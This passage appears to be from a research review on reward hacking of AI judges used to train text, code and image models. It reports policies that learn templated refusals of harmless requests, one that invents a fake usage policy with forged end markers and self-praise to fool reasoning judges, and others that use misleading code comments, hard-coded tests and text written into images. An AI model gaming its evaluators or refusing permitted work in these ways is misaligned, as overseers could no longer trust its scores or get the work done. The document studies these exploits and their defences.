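A bias that adds a fixed bonus to the score is cruder than any in an ordinary judge, so the step numbers are weak evidence of how soon real hacking would start. The biases themselves are realistic, however. The paper cites several earlier projects in which policies trained on rubrics began to use self-praise or a flattering tone even though nobody had planted a preference for it.

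### Templated refusals

A policy can also score well by refusing to do the task. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in models that had to decide which questions about images to answer, where some questions were harmless and others risky. The policies readily learned to refuse when refusing was rewarded. However, the reward came from fixed rules, and a large vision-language model evaluated the results only afterwards, so these runs do not show what a policy learns from an AI judge.

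One set of rules covered only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The policies began to refuse harmless questions too. With a 2-billion-parameter policy, the evaluating model classed 42.6 percent of outputs on clear-cut questions and 48.1 percent on ambiguous ones as reward hacking. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, the figure for clear-cut questions was 18.3 percent, but 54.9 percent of the policy's answers were still worse than those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

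A second set of rules also compared the output with keywords from a reference answer, which reduced the 2-billion-parameter policy's rate from 42.6 to 25.5 percent. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised the rate slightly, to 27.7 percent, since a policy can mention objects without having looked for them. Yao and colleagues report that a vision-language judge checked such evidence better than keywords did, but they tested it on a different task, answering questions about charts.

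### An invented usage policy

The most elaborate exploit of this kind, which also begins with a refusal, appears in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring makes a better training judge. They borrowed the design of Gao and colleagues, using one strong model, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 models as judges.

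The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score straight away. The main reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores (distillation). The researchers then trained them with GRPO, which rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. They trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, then used the gold judge to score the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

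With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the highest possible score from the training judge, while their gold scores followed the familiar curve, rising and then falling. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A KL penalty, tested at four strengths with the largest non-reasoning judge, did not prevent the fall either.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Such a curve would usually count as a success.

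The researchers then read the outputs. One request asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused, claiming that "platform policy" did not allow it to write any kind of text. It then added a made-up end-of-response marker and a note, phrased as if from someone else, that the response had correctly refused and offered alternatives. Next, it wrote out the supposed platform policy, which banned essays, personal development plans and advice on habits, and repeated that the request broke these rules and that the refusal was right.

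The gold judge gave this a 9. Its written reasoning treated the invented policy as real, so it concluded that the refusal was correct and added, "There's no adversarial content." The researchers looked at more than 100 outputs from the trained policy and found the same strategy throughout.

After seeing adversarial outputs in early experiments, Liu and colleagues had already marked off the policy's response with special text and told the judge to rate any response written to win a high score as very poor. They later rewrote the prompt to target this particular pattern and added rules to the system message, which is supposed to take priority over everything else, but the gold judge still failed to detect the pattern.

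In this experiment, then, the gold check failed along with the training judge, and only people reading the outputs noticed. The two models were not independent, because the training judge had learned to reason by copying the gold judge. A policy that learned to fool the copy was therefore likely to fool the original as well. The researchers' other runs support this explanation:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did the gold score stay high? |
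|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | No |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | No |
| Reasoning without distillation, 8 billion | 86.0 | No |
| Reasoning with distillation, 4 billion | 85.9 | Yes |
| Reasoning with distillation, 8 billion | 89.3 | Yes |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement.)

Although the third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on ordinary answers, and both reasoned before scoring, only the one that had copied the gold judge's reasoning led to policies with high gold scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential and suggest that such detailed supervision works better than scores alone. The result also fits a less encouraging reading, in which the reasoning passed on the gold judge's blind spots along with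 its standards. Gold scores cannot show which reading is right, because the gold judge rates the invented policies as excellent work.

Longer reasoning helped by the same measure. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges on short, medium and long versions of the gold judge's reasoning, averaging about 43, 200 and 980 tokens. The shortest reasoning led to the worst hacking, and the longest to the highest gold scores. But reasoning does not protect every judge. When Zhao and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B reason and take a majority vote over five verdicts, its average false-positive rate on their ten replies rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. The same change lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's rate from 66.8 to 50.9 percent.

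Distillation cannot fully explain this, because the invented policies also fooled a judge that was not used in training. Liu and colleagues entered the Llama policy in the second version of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In creative writing it beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90 percent of the time. Its score of 89.6 was just behind that of OpenAI's o3, at 92.4, and ahead of those of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, which are far more capable models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may judge answers in similar ways, so GPT-4.1 is not a wholly unrelated judge.

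The trick worked less well on Arena-Hard's harder questions, mostly about software and mathematics, where the same policy scored 39.1, about level with Qwen3-32B. The two policies that started from Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models.

A second Llama policy did not have this trouble with the hard questions. Its training judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, compared answers in pairs rather than scoring them one at a time. This policy learned instead to offer an answer surrounded by fake end-of-file markers and praise for itself. It also restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to take these for the user's real requirements and marked the other answer down for missing them.

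With Arena-Hard's usual correction for style, this policy scored 90.8 in creative writing and 86.2 on the hard questions, where o3 scored 86.8. Without the correction, the policy came first in both categories, at 99.2 and 97.2. It did this well on the hard questions even though the judge is instructed to write its own answer to them before looking at the other two.

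## What happens when a model judges code without running it

When the models being trained learned to invent usage policies, the gold check was a second language model, and it failed along with the training judge. Code can instead be checked by running it. A program that sorts a list wrongly will fail a test even if its comments describe it as correct, so researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with what the program does.

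Many developers still rely on judges that only read code. Running a program takes time and a sandbox (an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm), and somebody has to write the tests.

### Reading code and running it

A policy trained on test results can learn to game the tests. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached a 92 percent pass rate on a Python benchmark by copying the tests in its prompt into its code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measures similar tricks, such as hard-coding the expected outputs or editing the test files. Fooling a judge that reads code without running it is a separate problem, because the judge can accept a program that fails every test.

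Tests are also an imperfect ground truth. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a model has fixed a real software bug. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to exploit the tests, those for 57.8 percent of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the true fix. A language model predicted that certain new tests would block the bad patches, but it was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that could be settled by running the code.

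### Comments and names that sway a judge

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how far verdicts depend on features that don't affect what a program does. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 problems from a beginners' programming contest, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution. They removed all comments, then added misleading comments, renamed variables or inserted unused functions. Six models from 2024 and 2025 judged the altered programs without seeing a reference solution.

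The table gives the percentage of wrong Python programs that four of the judges accepted.

| Judge | Unaltered | Comment "correct code" | Comment implying an expert author | Random 24-letter variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 49.0 | 39.2 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5 | 48.2 | 39.8 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3 | 34.7 | 18.7 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.5 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 18.1 |

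The two-word comment made judges more lenient than any other change did, across all models and languages. Claims of authority had a much smaller effect, with almost none on Claude or the larger Llama model.

Moon and colleagues then varied the length of the names in Python programs, with Gemini as the judge. One-letter names made Gemini stricter. Names of two or more letters made it accept more programs, both correct and incorrect, and the effect grew with length, although people find long random names hard to read. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across the judges, but adding eight raised Gemini's false-positive rate from 36.5 to 53.4 percent.

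Comments can also make a judge reject correct code. When a comment described the wrong task, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5 to 59.8 percent.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before its verdict helped only a little. The "correct code" comment then raised its false-positive rate by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but Gemini also accepted fewer of the unaltered correct programs, 63.8 percent instead of 79.7 percent.

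All of these results come from probes in which researchers inserted the comments and names themselves and trained no policy on the verdicts. The figures therefore show what a judge would reward, but not what a policy would learn. A policy would probably come across some of these tricks much more often than others. It might easily write a comment saying its code is correct, but it would seldom name a variable with 24 random letters.

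Wrong code can also become more convincing without any such trick. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-6 Sol, on patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. After allowing for differences between the issues, the judges' false-positive rates were 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The study did not train any agent against these judges, so a frozen judge may become less reliable simply because the policy is getting better at programming.

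### Wrong programs that look right

Zhou, who argues that reference-free judges reward whatever looks right, also tested the idea on code. Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions to 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, and then judged them itself without seeing the tests. It had no training on its own verdicts. About 30.1 percent of its programs passed the tests. As judge, it accepted 88.1 percent of the programs that passed and 44.5 percent of those that failed, so the share it accepted overall was

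0.301 × 0.881 + 0.699 × 0.445 = 0.576

This is 0.275 above the true pass rate.

Other judges made many of the same mistakes. Gemma-3-12B accepted 60 percent of the wrong programs and Qwen3-8B accepted 25.7 percent. All three judges accepted the same 16.4 percent of wrong programs, about 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Llama-3.1-8B was hardly usable. With a strict prompt it accepted none of the wrong programs but only 10 percent of the correct ones, and with a more balanced prompt it accepted 92 percent of the wrong programs and 97 percent of the correct ones.

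Zhou then applied best-of-n sampling to the same problems, with the same model as judge. Going from one program per problem to 16 increased the gap between the judge's pass rate and the tests' from 0.20 to 0.588. The share of chosen programs that really worked hardly changed, going from 27 to 29 percent. (The single-program gap is 0.20 here and 0.275 above because the earlier figure leaves out verdicts that Zhou's software could not read.)

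This is clearest when the policy cannot solve a problem. All 16 programs are then wrong, and each extra one gives the judge another chance to accept one by mistake. The experiment cannot show whether training would make the wrong programs even more convincing.

Zhou's remedy, making the judge commit to its own answer first, is harder to apply to code because two correct programs can look quite different, so the judge sketched its own algorithm before scoring instead. With 16 programs per problem, this reduced the gap for the 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.378 to 0.227. The gap for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge rose slightly, from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong. A 14-billion-parameter judge had about the same gap as the 8-billion one, at 0.225. Requiring a complete, runnable program instead of a sketch gave similar results.

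### Code that Python cannot run

A judge can even fail to notice that code is too broken to start. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), Fetanat compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 421 Python problems: the original model, one trained with GRPO on test results, and one trained with GRPO on the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. This judge saw a reference solution along with each answer.

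An earlier run had saved 32 answers to each problem. Fetanat later generated 128 more from the released model files, on different hardware. The original model behaved as before, but most of the code from the two trained versions was now invalid (empty or not parseable by Python).

| Version | Invalid answers, first run (%) | Invalid answers, second run (%) | Judge Pass@128 (%) | Judge plus syntax check, Pass@128 (%) | Execution Pass@128 (%) |
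|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39 | 0.40 | 97.15 | 97.15 | 44.18 |
| Trained on tests | 0.42 | 63.04 | 95.25 | 66.27 | 30.17 |
| Trained on the judge | 0.42 | 66.90 | 96.44 | 66.51 | 28.27 |

(Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k answers to a problem succeeds. The last three columns are for the second run.)

The judge's scores barely reflected the damage. For the version trained on the judge, Pass@32 fell from 96.67 percent in the first run to 93.95 percent in the second. Almost all the errors were surplus or mismatched closing brackets, as in "for i in range(1, len(numbers))):", which stop Python from running any of the program. The judge accepted 60.6 percent of this version's invalid answers and 83.4 percent of its valid ones.

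The surviving records don't show what caused the damage. It affected the version trained on tests almost as badly, and both trained versions had written valid code in the first run. A corrupted file, a fault in loading the models or a changed prompt format could be responsible. The study therefore shows that a judge can fail to notice broken code, but not that a policy learned to exploit that failure.

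A controlled test supports this reading. Fetanat added one extra bracket to about 60 percent of the original model's answers, and the judge's Pass@32 fell from 96.20 to 95.96 percent. With a bracket added to nearly every answer, the judge's Pass@32 was still 91.92 percent, while the score from running the code was zero.

Pass@k makes such damage especially hard to see, because one accepted answer is enough for a problem to count as solved. If a judge had a 60 percent chance of accepting each broken answer, independently of the others, it would accept at least one of five broken answers 99 percent of the time. When the judge did the scoring, the original model's lead over the version trained on the judge fell from 16 points with one attempt per problem to 0.7 points with 128. On the tests, the lead fell from 22.3 points to 15.9.

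The execution scores are too low because, on 257 of the problems, the prompt did not give the function name that the tests expected, so a correct program with another name could fail. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the original model's Pass@128 on these problems rose from 12.45 to 79.38 percent. The missing names therefore explain part of the 68-point gap between judge and test scores for the version trained on the judge. Comparing the three versions on the same tests is safer than relying on the size of that gap.

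A smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepted 30.4 percent of the same version's invalid answers, half the rate of the 72-billion-parameter model. It had also been less likely than the larger model to accept the empty replies that Zhao and colleagues tried.

Fetanat's remedy is a syntax gate, which counts the judge's approval only if Python can also parse the code. It needs no tests and does not run the program. With one attempt per problem, the gate lowered the score of the version trained on the judge from 68.10 to 27.59 percent, but lowered the original model's score by only 0.19 points. The gate cannot catch a program that parses but gives the wrong result.

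### Training on a reward model for code

Few experiments train a policy on a judge that only reads code and then run the code to check the results. Most work on reward hacking in code concerns tests, and *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) criticises some earlier benchmarks for focusing too much on them.

*ACECODER* (2025) was an early exception. It trained some policies on a learned reward model and others on test results. *RLAC* (2025) reports that training on the ACECODER reward model lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from 91.5 to 89.0, and calls this reward hacking. But the drop is about four problems, which is weak evidence that the policy learned an exploit.

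Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, tried to make this kind of training safe by placing several guards around a reward model:

1. The policy's reply must contain a single block of code. The software discards replies that scatter fragments over several blocks.
2. Python's parser checks the syntax. If the code fails either check, an empty answer replaces it and gets a reward of 0.
3. Valid code always gets more than 0. The software converts the reward model's raw score z into ln(1 + e^z), so a raw score of −2 becomes 0.13 and a raw score of 10 stays almost exactly 10.

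The conversion matters because a Bradley–Terry reward model can give negative raw scores. Without the conversion, a valid but poor program could score lower than broken code, which gets 0. Zhu and colleagues also kept a KL penalty, which they found helped stabilise training.

The judge's training data provides another guard. The reward model learned from 52,574 pairs of programs. In each pair, one program had passed every test and the other had failed at least one. The researchers also added programs written for a different problem as bad examples, to stop the policy from earning a high score with good code for the wrong problem.

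They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different rewards and ran the resulting programs on four benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Average score by execution (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 29.3 |
| Skywork with the syntax and reward guards | 32.0 |
| ACECODER reward model | 33.2 |
| Test results | 37.0 |
| CodeScaler with the guards | 38.6 |

Adding the guards to Skywork gained 2.7 points, and replacing Skywork with CodeScaler, the better judge, gained another 6.6. The comparison does not include CodeScaler without its guards, so it doesn't show how much a good judge needs them. CodeScaler also owes its quality to running code, because its training labels came from tests.

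In a larger run with 44,000 problems, training on Skywork collapsed. The replies became extremely long and the reward fell rapidly, which looks more like unstable training than a successful exploit. Training on the ACECODER reward model did not collapse, but performance declined throughout.

### Judges of software agents

A software agent reads files and runs commands in a repository over many steps before it submits a patch. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) used a judge to train such agents. The judge reads the whole record of these steps and estimates the probability that the patch resolves the issue.

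Shum and colleagues first compared two judges that seemed equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the judges were used for training, one run progressed steadily and the other collapsed. The judge used in the failed run was worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones across the whole range, and its scores were poorly calibrated. When a judge is well calibrated, nine in ten of the patches it scores at 0.9 work. Shum and colleagues blame these weaknesses for the collapse and do not describe any exploit that the agent learned.

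Combining their better judge with tests gave a success rate of 54.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 percent for tests alone. Training on the judge alone improved results faster at first but ended weaker, which the researchers attribute to errors in its scores. The combined reward was 1 plus the judge's score for a patch that resolved the issue, the judge's score alone for one that did not, and the judge's score minus 0.5 for unfinished work. The judge's score lies between 0 and 1, so a failed patch could never receive a higher reward than a successful one. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same safeguard, letting a model's preferences adjust the reward but never rank a failing attempt above a passing one.

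*SWE-World* (2026) replaced code execution during training with models that simulate test results and assign the reward. Reinforcement learning still raised the success rate of its 32-billion-parameter agent from 52.0 to 55.0 percent, so training without execution does not always lead to reward hacking.

The closest example of a learned exploit involves web pages. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reports that judges reading a page's source code are vulnerable to policies that gain reward through length. The team's alternative judge opens the page in a live browser, clicks through it as a user would and scores what happens. The team says this makes the judge resistant to the exploit.

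## What image generators learn from fixed image judges

Nobody can run an image to see whether it works. A program can check some parts of a request, such as the number of animals or the wording on a sign, but the quality of the whole picture is a matter of human judgement. Developers therefore train image generators on several kinds of AI judge:

- Preference models, such as HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore, are reward models that learn from people's choices between images.
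- Object detectors, such as Grounding DINO, look for the things that the prompt mentions.
- Text readers use optical character recognition (OCR) to compare the lettering in the image with the wording in the prompt.
- Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, describe the image or answer a question about it.

Detectors and text readers score only a small part of the request. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, give typical formulas for text and counting:

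text score = 1 − (edits needed to correct the lettering / characters requested), with a minimum of 0

counting score = 1 − (difference between the number found and the number requested / number requested)

Suppose a prompt asks for a bakery with a sign reading "OPEN LATE". If the sign in the image reads "OPEN LAT", it is one edit away from the nine-character target, so it scores 0.89. The formula doesn't measure whether the image shows a bakery, so the right words on a blank page would score 1.

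### Two ways to train on an image judge

Most of the generators in these experiments turn random noise into an image over a series of steps. Developers can train them by passing the judge's gradient into the generator, or by sampling images and using reinforcement learning.

The gradient shows how the judge's score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, a method that passes this gradient back through the generation steps to the generator's weights. According to the handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), DRaFT usually passes it through only the last few steps.

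Reinforcement learning needs only the score of the finished image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) presents DDPO, a method that treats each generation step as an action. DDPO samples 256 images at a time and makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Newer methods apply GRPO to images, using the same advantage formula as for text. They add extra noise during generation to get a varied group of images. Wang and Yu found that some of this noise remains in the finished images and can mislead preference models.

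Researchers suspected that gradient training would make the judge easier to exploit because it resembles an adversarial attack, in which an attacker follows a classifier's gradient to find a tiny pixel change that alters its output. Gradient training also follows the judge's gradient, but it changes the generator's weights instead of a single image. Reinforcement learning can reward only the exploits that the generator produces, whereas the gradient can point towards one that no sampled image contains yet.

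In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) tested this explanation by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPS. They measured the sharpness of the judge's scores, meaning how far an image's score falls after the most damaging tiny change to its pixels. As sharpness rose, the images scored worse on two other preference models, PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This is only suggestive, because two quantities that both drift during training will correlate anyway. Their remedy leaves the judge unchanged but trains the generator on the lowest score in a small neighbourhood around each image.

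*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) compared five training methods using ImageReward as the judge. A gradient method called ReFL raised the average score from 0.17 to 1.29, more than any other method, but ranked fourth with human raters. ReFL and DRaFT often produced over-detailed images full of high-frequency noise, which is fine texture that does not belong in the scene. The paper's own reinforcement learning method reached 0.85 but ranked first with the raters. That method also kept training on ordinary images to prevent over-optimisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient.

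Reinforcement learning does not reliably prevent exploits either. Black and colleagues report on their project page that DDPO eventually destroyed all meaningful content in the images with every objective they tried.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

One of the earliest exploits of a vision-language judge comes from the DDPO experiments. The judge, LLaVA, wrote a short description of each image, and a second model measured how closely the description matched the meaning of the prompt. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way on prompts that specified a number of animals. In one case, the generator produced an image of eight turtles with "sixx ttutttas" written above them, and the garbled writing led LLaVA to judge that there were six.

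This is a typographic attack, in which writing in an image overrides what the image shows. It works because the judge can read. A detector that counted the turtles would have given the image 0.67 under the counting formula above, regardless of the caption.

Other changes were harder to classify. When the prompts described animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, the images matched the prompts better as training went on, but they also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues say that such scenes may usually be cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily. In another run, they trained the generator on scores from an aesthetic predictor that had learned from 176,000 human ratings. Most of the top-rated images were artworks, and the generator shifted from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings, which is an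 exploit only if the user wanted a photograph.

For their comparisons, Black and colleagues manually selected the last version of each generator before it deteriorated. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this kind of early stopping does not address the causes of reward hacking.

### Saturated colours, simple scenes and extra limbs

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared what one generator learns from different judges. They trained the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four rewards: HPS alone, the object detector Grounding DINO alone, the two together, or a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt (the alignment judge).

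Training on HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. The aesthetic score rose with the HPS score, but the images matched their prompts less well. With the smaller generator, the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

With the detector and the alignment judge, the generator instead learned to make simple scenes centred on the requested objects, which are easy to detect. The images matched their prompts better but became less varied and less realistic, and their aesthetic and human-preference scores fell. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours remained oversaturated because training still favoured gains in HPS.

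Under all four rewards, the generators produced structural artifacts such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether existing judges detect such defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images with human labels. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one contained artifacts.

| Judge | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy (%) |
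|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80 |

(Accuracy counts a tie as half a correct answer.)

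The existing judges scored between 39 and 68 percent, where guessing would give 50, but they failed in different ways. HPS did little better than guessing. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score gave the flawed image the higher score in about three pairs out of five, so training on them could encourage artifacts. Grounding DINO usually gave both images the same score, so training on it would do little to discourage an extra limb.

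Some of the artifacts may therefore be defects that training failed to remove, rather than tricks the generator learned. Scores from ArtifactReward, the researchers' own detector of such defects, did not meaningfully improve during training under any of the four rewards. This is consistent with new artifacts, but also with old ones that no judge penalised.

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from about 200 labelled images without training any weights. They first asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts. A program then repeatedly collected the images the model had misjudged, asked for an explanation of the errors, rewrote the question and kept the best versions. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability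 of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

The 80 percent figure may be too optimistic if the test pairs overlap with the images used to tune the question. The early result for the judge prompt in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* was also too optimistic.

As an added training reward, ArtifactReward made the images more realistic according to GPT-4o, which scored them on a benchmark called WISE:

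| Training reward | 1 billion, alone | 1 billion, with ArtifactReward | 7 billion, alone | 7 billion, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Alignment judge | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

For the larger generator, training on HPS or the detector alone reduced realism, and adding ArtifactReward raised it well above the starting level. The smaller generator became more realistic under every reward, perhaps because it was so poor to begin with. The main drawback of adding ArtifactReward was a lower aesthetic score. With HPS as the other reward, the larger generator's score fell from 0.65 to 0.58, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

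The gain was less certain on a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned judges. For the smaller generator, the perceptual score rose from 0.424 to 0.446 with HPS, but only from 0.448 to 0.449 with HPS and the detector. Both benchmarks rely on AI judges, so neither measures how much people would notice. ArtifactReward is also a frozen judge and may have loopholes. For example, a generator might learn a style that makes its distortions look deliberate, although Hong and colleagues report no such case.

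### A patch and the next exploit

Wang and Pang (2026), in *DiffusionRVGE*, describe an exploit, several attempts to stop it, and a second exploit that got past one of those attempts. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reinforcement learning method that does not use the judge's gradient. The only judge was a text reader, and the prompts asked for specific wording in a scene.

The text score rose from 0.59 to 0.98 within 120 updates. The generator often achieved this by replacing the requested scene with large text on a flat background. Two other methods that trained the same model on text scores did less damage:

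| Training | Text score | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.59 | 0.63 | 22.34 | 5.36 |
| Text only, Flow-GRPO | 0.96 | 0.66 | 21.94 | 5.18 |
| Text only, DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 0.54 | 21.63 | 5.19 |
| Text only, DiffusionRVGE | 0.98 | 0.15 | 20.32 | 4.65 |
| Text with a quality floor, DiffusionRVGE | 0.97 | 0.51 | 22.17 | 5.64 |

(GenEval uses a detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions.)

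Since the text scores are almost equal, how badly the rest of the image degrades depends on the training method as well as the judge. Flow-GRPO, for instance, uses a KL penalty.

Wang and Pang first tried several simpler fixes. Penalising departures from the starting model prevented the flat pages but removed the signal for better text. Training only on the failed images still led to flat pages. Adding PickScore to the reward preserved the scenes, but the text score stalled near 0.85. A fixed minimum for quality worked until the generator's typical image exceeded it. The minimum then had no effect, and the text score stalled at 0.93.

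They then set a floor that moved with the generator. For each image, they computed a quality score q from PickScore and two other judges, CLIPScore and HPS. They compared it with the average q of all the images for the same prompt:

reward = text score + 10 × min(q − average q + m, 0)

The margin m sets how far an image can fall below the average without a penalty. An image 0.05 below the average loses half a point if the margin is zero and nothing if the margin is 0.06.

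The published averages indicate why this stops the flat page. The generator trained only on text works out to have a q about 0.21 lower than the starting model's. If one flat page appeared among images of the starting model's quality, it would lose about 2.1 points with no margin and 1.5 with a margin of 0.06. Perfect text earns only 1 point, which would not offset either penalty. But if every image for a prompt were a flat page, the average would fall too and the penalty would disappear, so the floor has to discourage flat pages before they take over.

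When Wang and Pang used the 0.06 margin from the start, the text score reached 0.95 within 40 updates. This time the generator used a cartoon signboard as a template for different prompts. The signboard's PickScore was about the same as the starting model's, so the floor did not penalise it. The quality judges could distinguish a scene from a blank page, but they scored each image separately and so could not detect that the generator kept drawing the same scene.

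In response, the researchers began with no margin, then raised it to 0.03 after 40 updates and to 0.06 after 100. After 150 updates the text score was 0.97, and the images they inspected still contained the requested scenes. But many of the images had a sign in the centre and neon-style lettering, and the GenEval score was still below the starting model's.

The researchers also measured this sameness by shrinking images to 8 by 8 pixels and correlating their brightness across prompts. The average correlation was 0.05 for the starting model and 0.51 for the final one. In two earlier runs that ended in flat pages, it was 0.93 and 0.52. The floor brought back the scenes, but their layouts still lacked variety. These findings rest on a few runs and the researchers' own inspection of samples, without a formal human evaluation.

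### Why images go wrong

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* attributes reward hacking to flaws in the judges and treats hacking as a way to discover those flaws. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues instead that hacking is unavoidable whenever training maximises the expected score. If a judge gives one picture of a dog 0.95 and another 0.94, a generator that maximises its average score will draw only the first, even if both scores are fair. According to the paper, randomly switching off parts of the judge does not help, because training then maximises a new score in the same way.

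The two sides partly mean different things by "hacking". The 2024 proof concerns a loss of variety, which can happen even with a perfect judge. It does not explain why a judge would score a distorted tennis racket above a normal one.

In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) propose a third explanation. They picture natural images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of all possible pixel arrangements. A pretrained generator turns noise into points on or near this surface. Ideally, further training would only make the generator favour the better points on it. But training also changes the paths from noise to image, so it can push the resulting images off the surface. The researchers call this manifold drift.

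Their theorem shows that if an update pushes an endpoint even partly at right angles to a smooth surface, any small enough step in that direction takes the endpoint off the surface. The theorem applies to any training objective, but it does not prove that a particular method makes such updates.

Han and colleagues tested the idea on FlowDPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse images. FlowDPO rewards the generator for reconstructing the better image accurately and the worse one inaccurately. A generator can get the worse image wrong by moving towards images that don't resemble natural ones.

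In a toy experiment, the surface was a three-dimensional landscape with two preferred hills. With FlowDPO's weakest restraint on change, 92 percent of the generated points landed in the preferred regions, but none were on the surface. The researchers' own method adds a term that keeps the generator close to the preferred examples. It put 92.7 percent of points in the preferred regions and 92.2 percent on the surface, so a high score did not require drifting off the surface.

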